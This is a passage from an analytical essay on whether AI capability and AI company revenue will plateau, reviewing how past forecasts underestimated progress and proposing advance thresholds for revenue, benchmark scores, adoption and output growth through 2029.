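Cape Fear Advisors (2026) show in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* how little can be concluded from the company's short history. Extending the third-quarter slowdown gives revenue of about $82 billion next year, whereas the slowest of eight growth rates they measured from the prospectus gives $193 billion. Anthropic has since disclosed an October run rate of $81 billion, so the lower forecast now requires growth to stop almost immediately, which looks unlikely but isn't impossible. The autumn figures don't rule out a demand ceiling at several times the present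 market.

### How much the forecasting record counts

Recent predictions of slow AI progress have a poor record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

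Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he expected the best FrontierMath score to be only 32 percent at the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

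Some forecasts were too high. Todd's median forecast for combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which would require growth of 72 percent in the two months after October. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of their scenario were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. But the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, well below Anthropic's actual run rate.

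This record is good evidence against the view that capability would level off by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence against a later plateau, because most of the mistakes had the same cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend continued, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all wrong together, so these misses aren't independent evidence.

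Faster growth is also weak evidence about how high the ceiling is. In a logistic model, forecasters who underestimated AI set the growth rate k too low, and raising k leaves the ceiling L unchanged. A higher k also means the market approaches the ceiling sooner. With a ceiling at 10 percent of world output, the market would reach half that level in about 3.7 years if k corresponded to tripling every year, and in about 2.6 years if it corresponded to growing fivefold.

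Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record should make people more doubtful of predictions that capability is about to stall than of predictions that AI will take a long time to dominate the economy.

### Thresholds to fix in advance

Any slowdown is easy to explain away after it happens, so it can help to decide beforehand which measures, sources and dates to use, and which results would change a forecaster's mind. The thresholds below are suggestions based on recent trends.

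| Measure | Source | Date | Evidence of a plateau | Evidence of continued growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Company filings and Epoch AI | End of 2027 | Below $200 billion | Above $350 billion |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | End of 2027 | Up less than 5 points in the year | Up more than 10 points |
| Longest 50 percent time horizon | METR | End of 2027 | Up less than threefold in the year | Up more than sixfold |
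| Share of US health care firms using AI | Census Bureau | End of 2027 | Below 31% | Above 38% |
| US output growth | Bureau of Economic Analysis | 2028 and 2029 | No threshold | Above 5.5% in both years |

From October 2026, reaching $350 billion would take growth of about 2.3-fold a year, close to the latest pace, while reaching only $200 billion would mean growth had slowed to about 44 percent a year. Anthropic's booked revenue should become easier to check, because the company is preparing to list on the Nasdaq exchange (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and listed American companies publish results every quarter. Forecasters should count OpenAI's revenue by OpenAI's usual method throughout, or an accounting change could move the total across a threshold.

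The two capability thresholds assume that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the Epoch index should rise by about 10 points a year, and time horizons have recently grown about tenfold. Time horizons also depend on how researchers calculate them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits new statistical models to METR's data and proposes different estimates, so forecasters should also choose the method beforehand. If METR's tasks again become too easy to measure the best models, forecasters should treat the result as missing.

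Output growth has no threshold for a plateau, because most economists expect ordinary growth even if AI keeps spreading. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, and 12 of them are below 3 percentage points. With the IMF's 2.3 percent for 2026 as a baseline, growth above 5.5 percent would exceed what all 12 imply. The years right after a recession shouldn't count, since recoveries can produce fast growth without AI.

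A result between the two thresholds should leave the forecast roughly where it was. If revenue falls below its lower threshold, a forecaster should still check four things before calling it a demand ceiling:

- Chip rents have stopped rising, so a shortage of computing isn't holding sales back.
- Customers aren't getting much more work done at lower prices.
- Investment didn't fall before use slowed.
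- No leading company is holding back a much better model.

If any of these checks fails, the forecaster should wait and repeat the measurements at the end of 2028. If all four pass and revenue is still below $200 billion a year later, a lasting ceiling on demand would be by far the most likely explanation.
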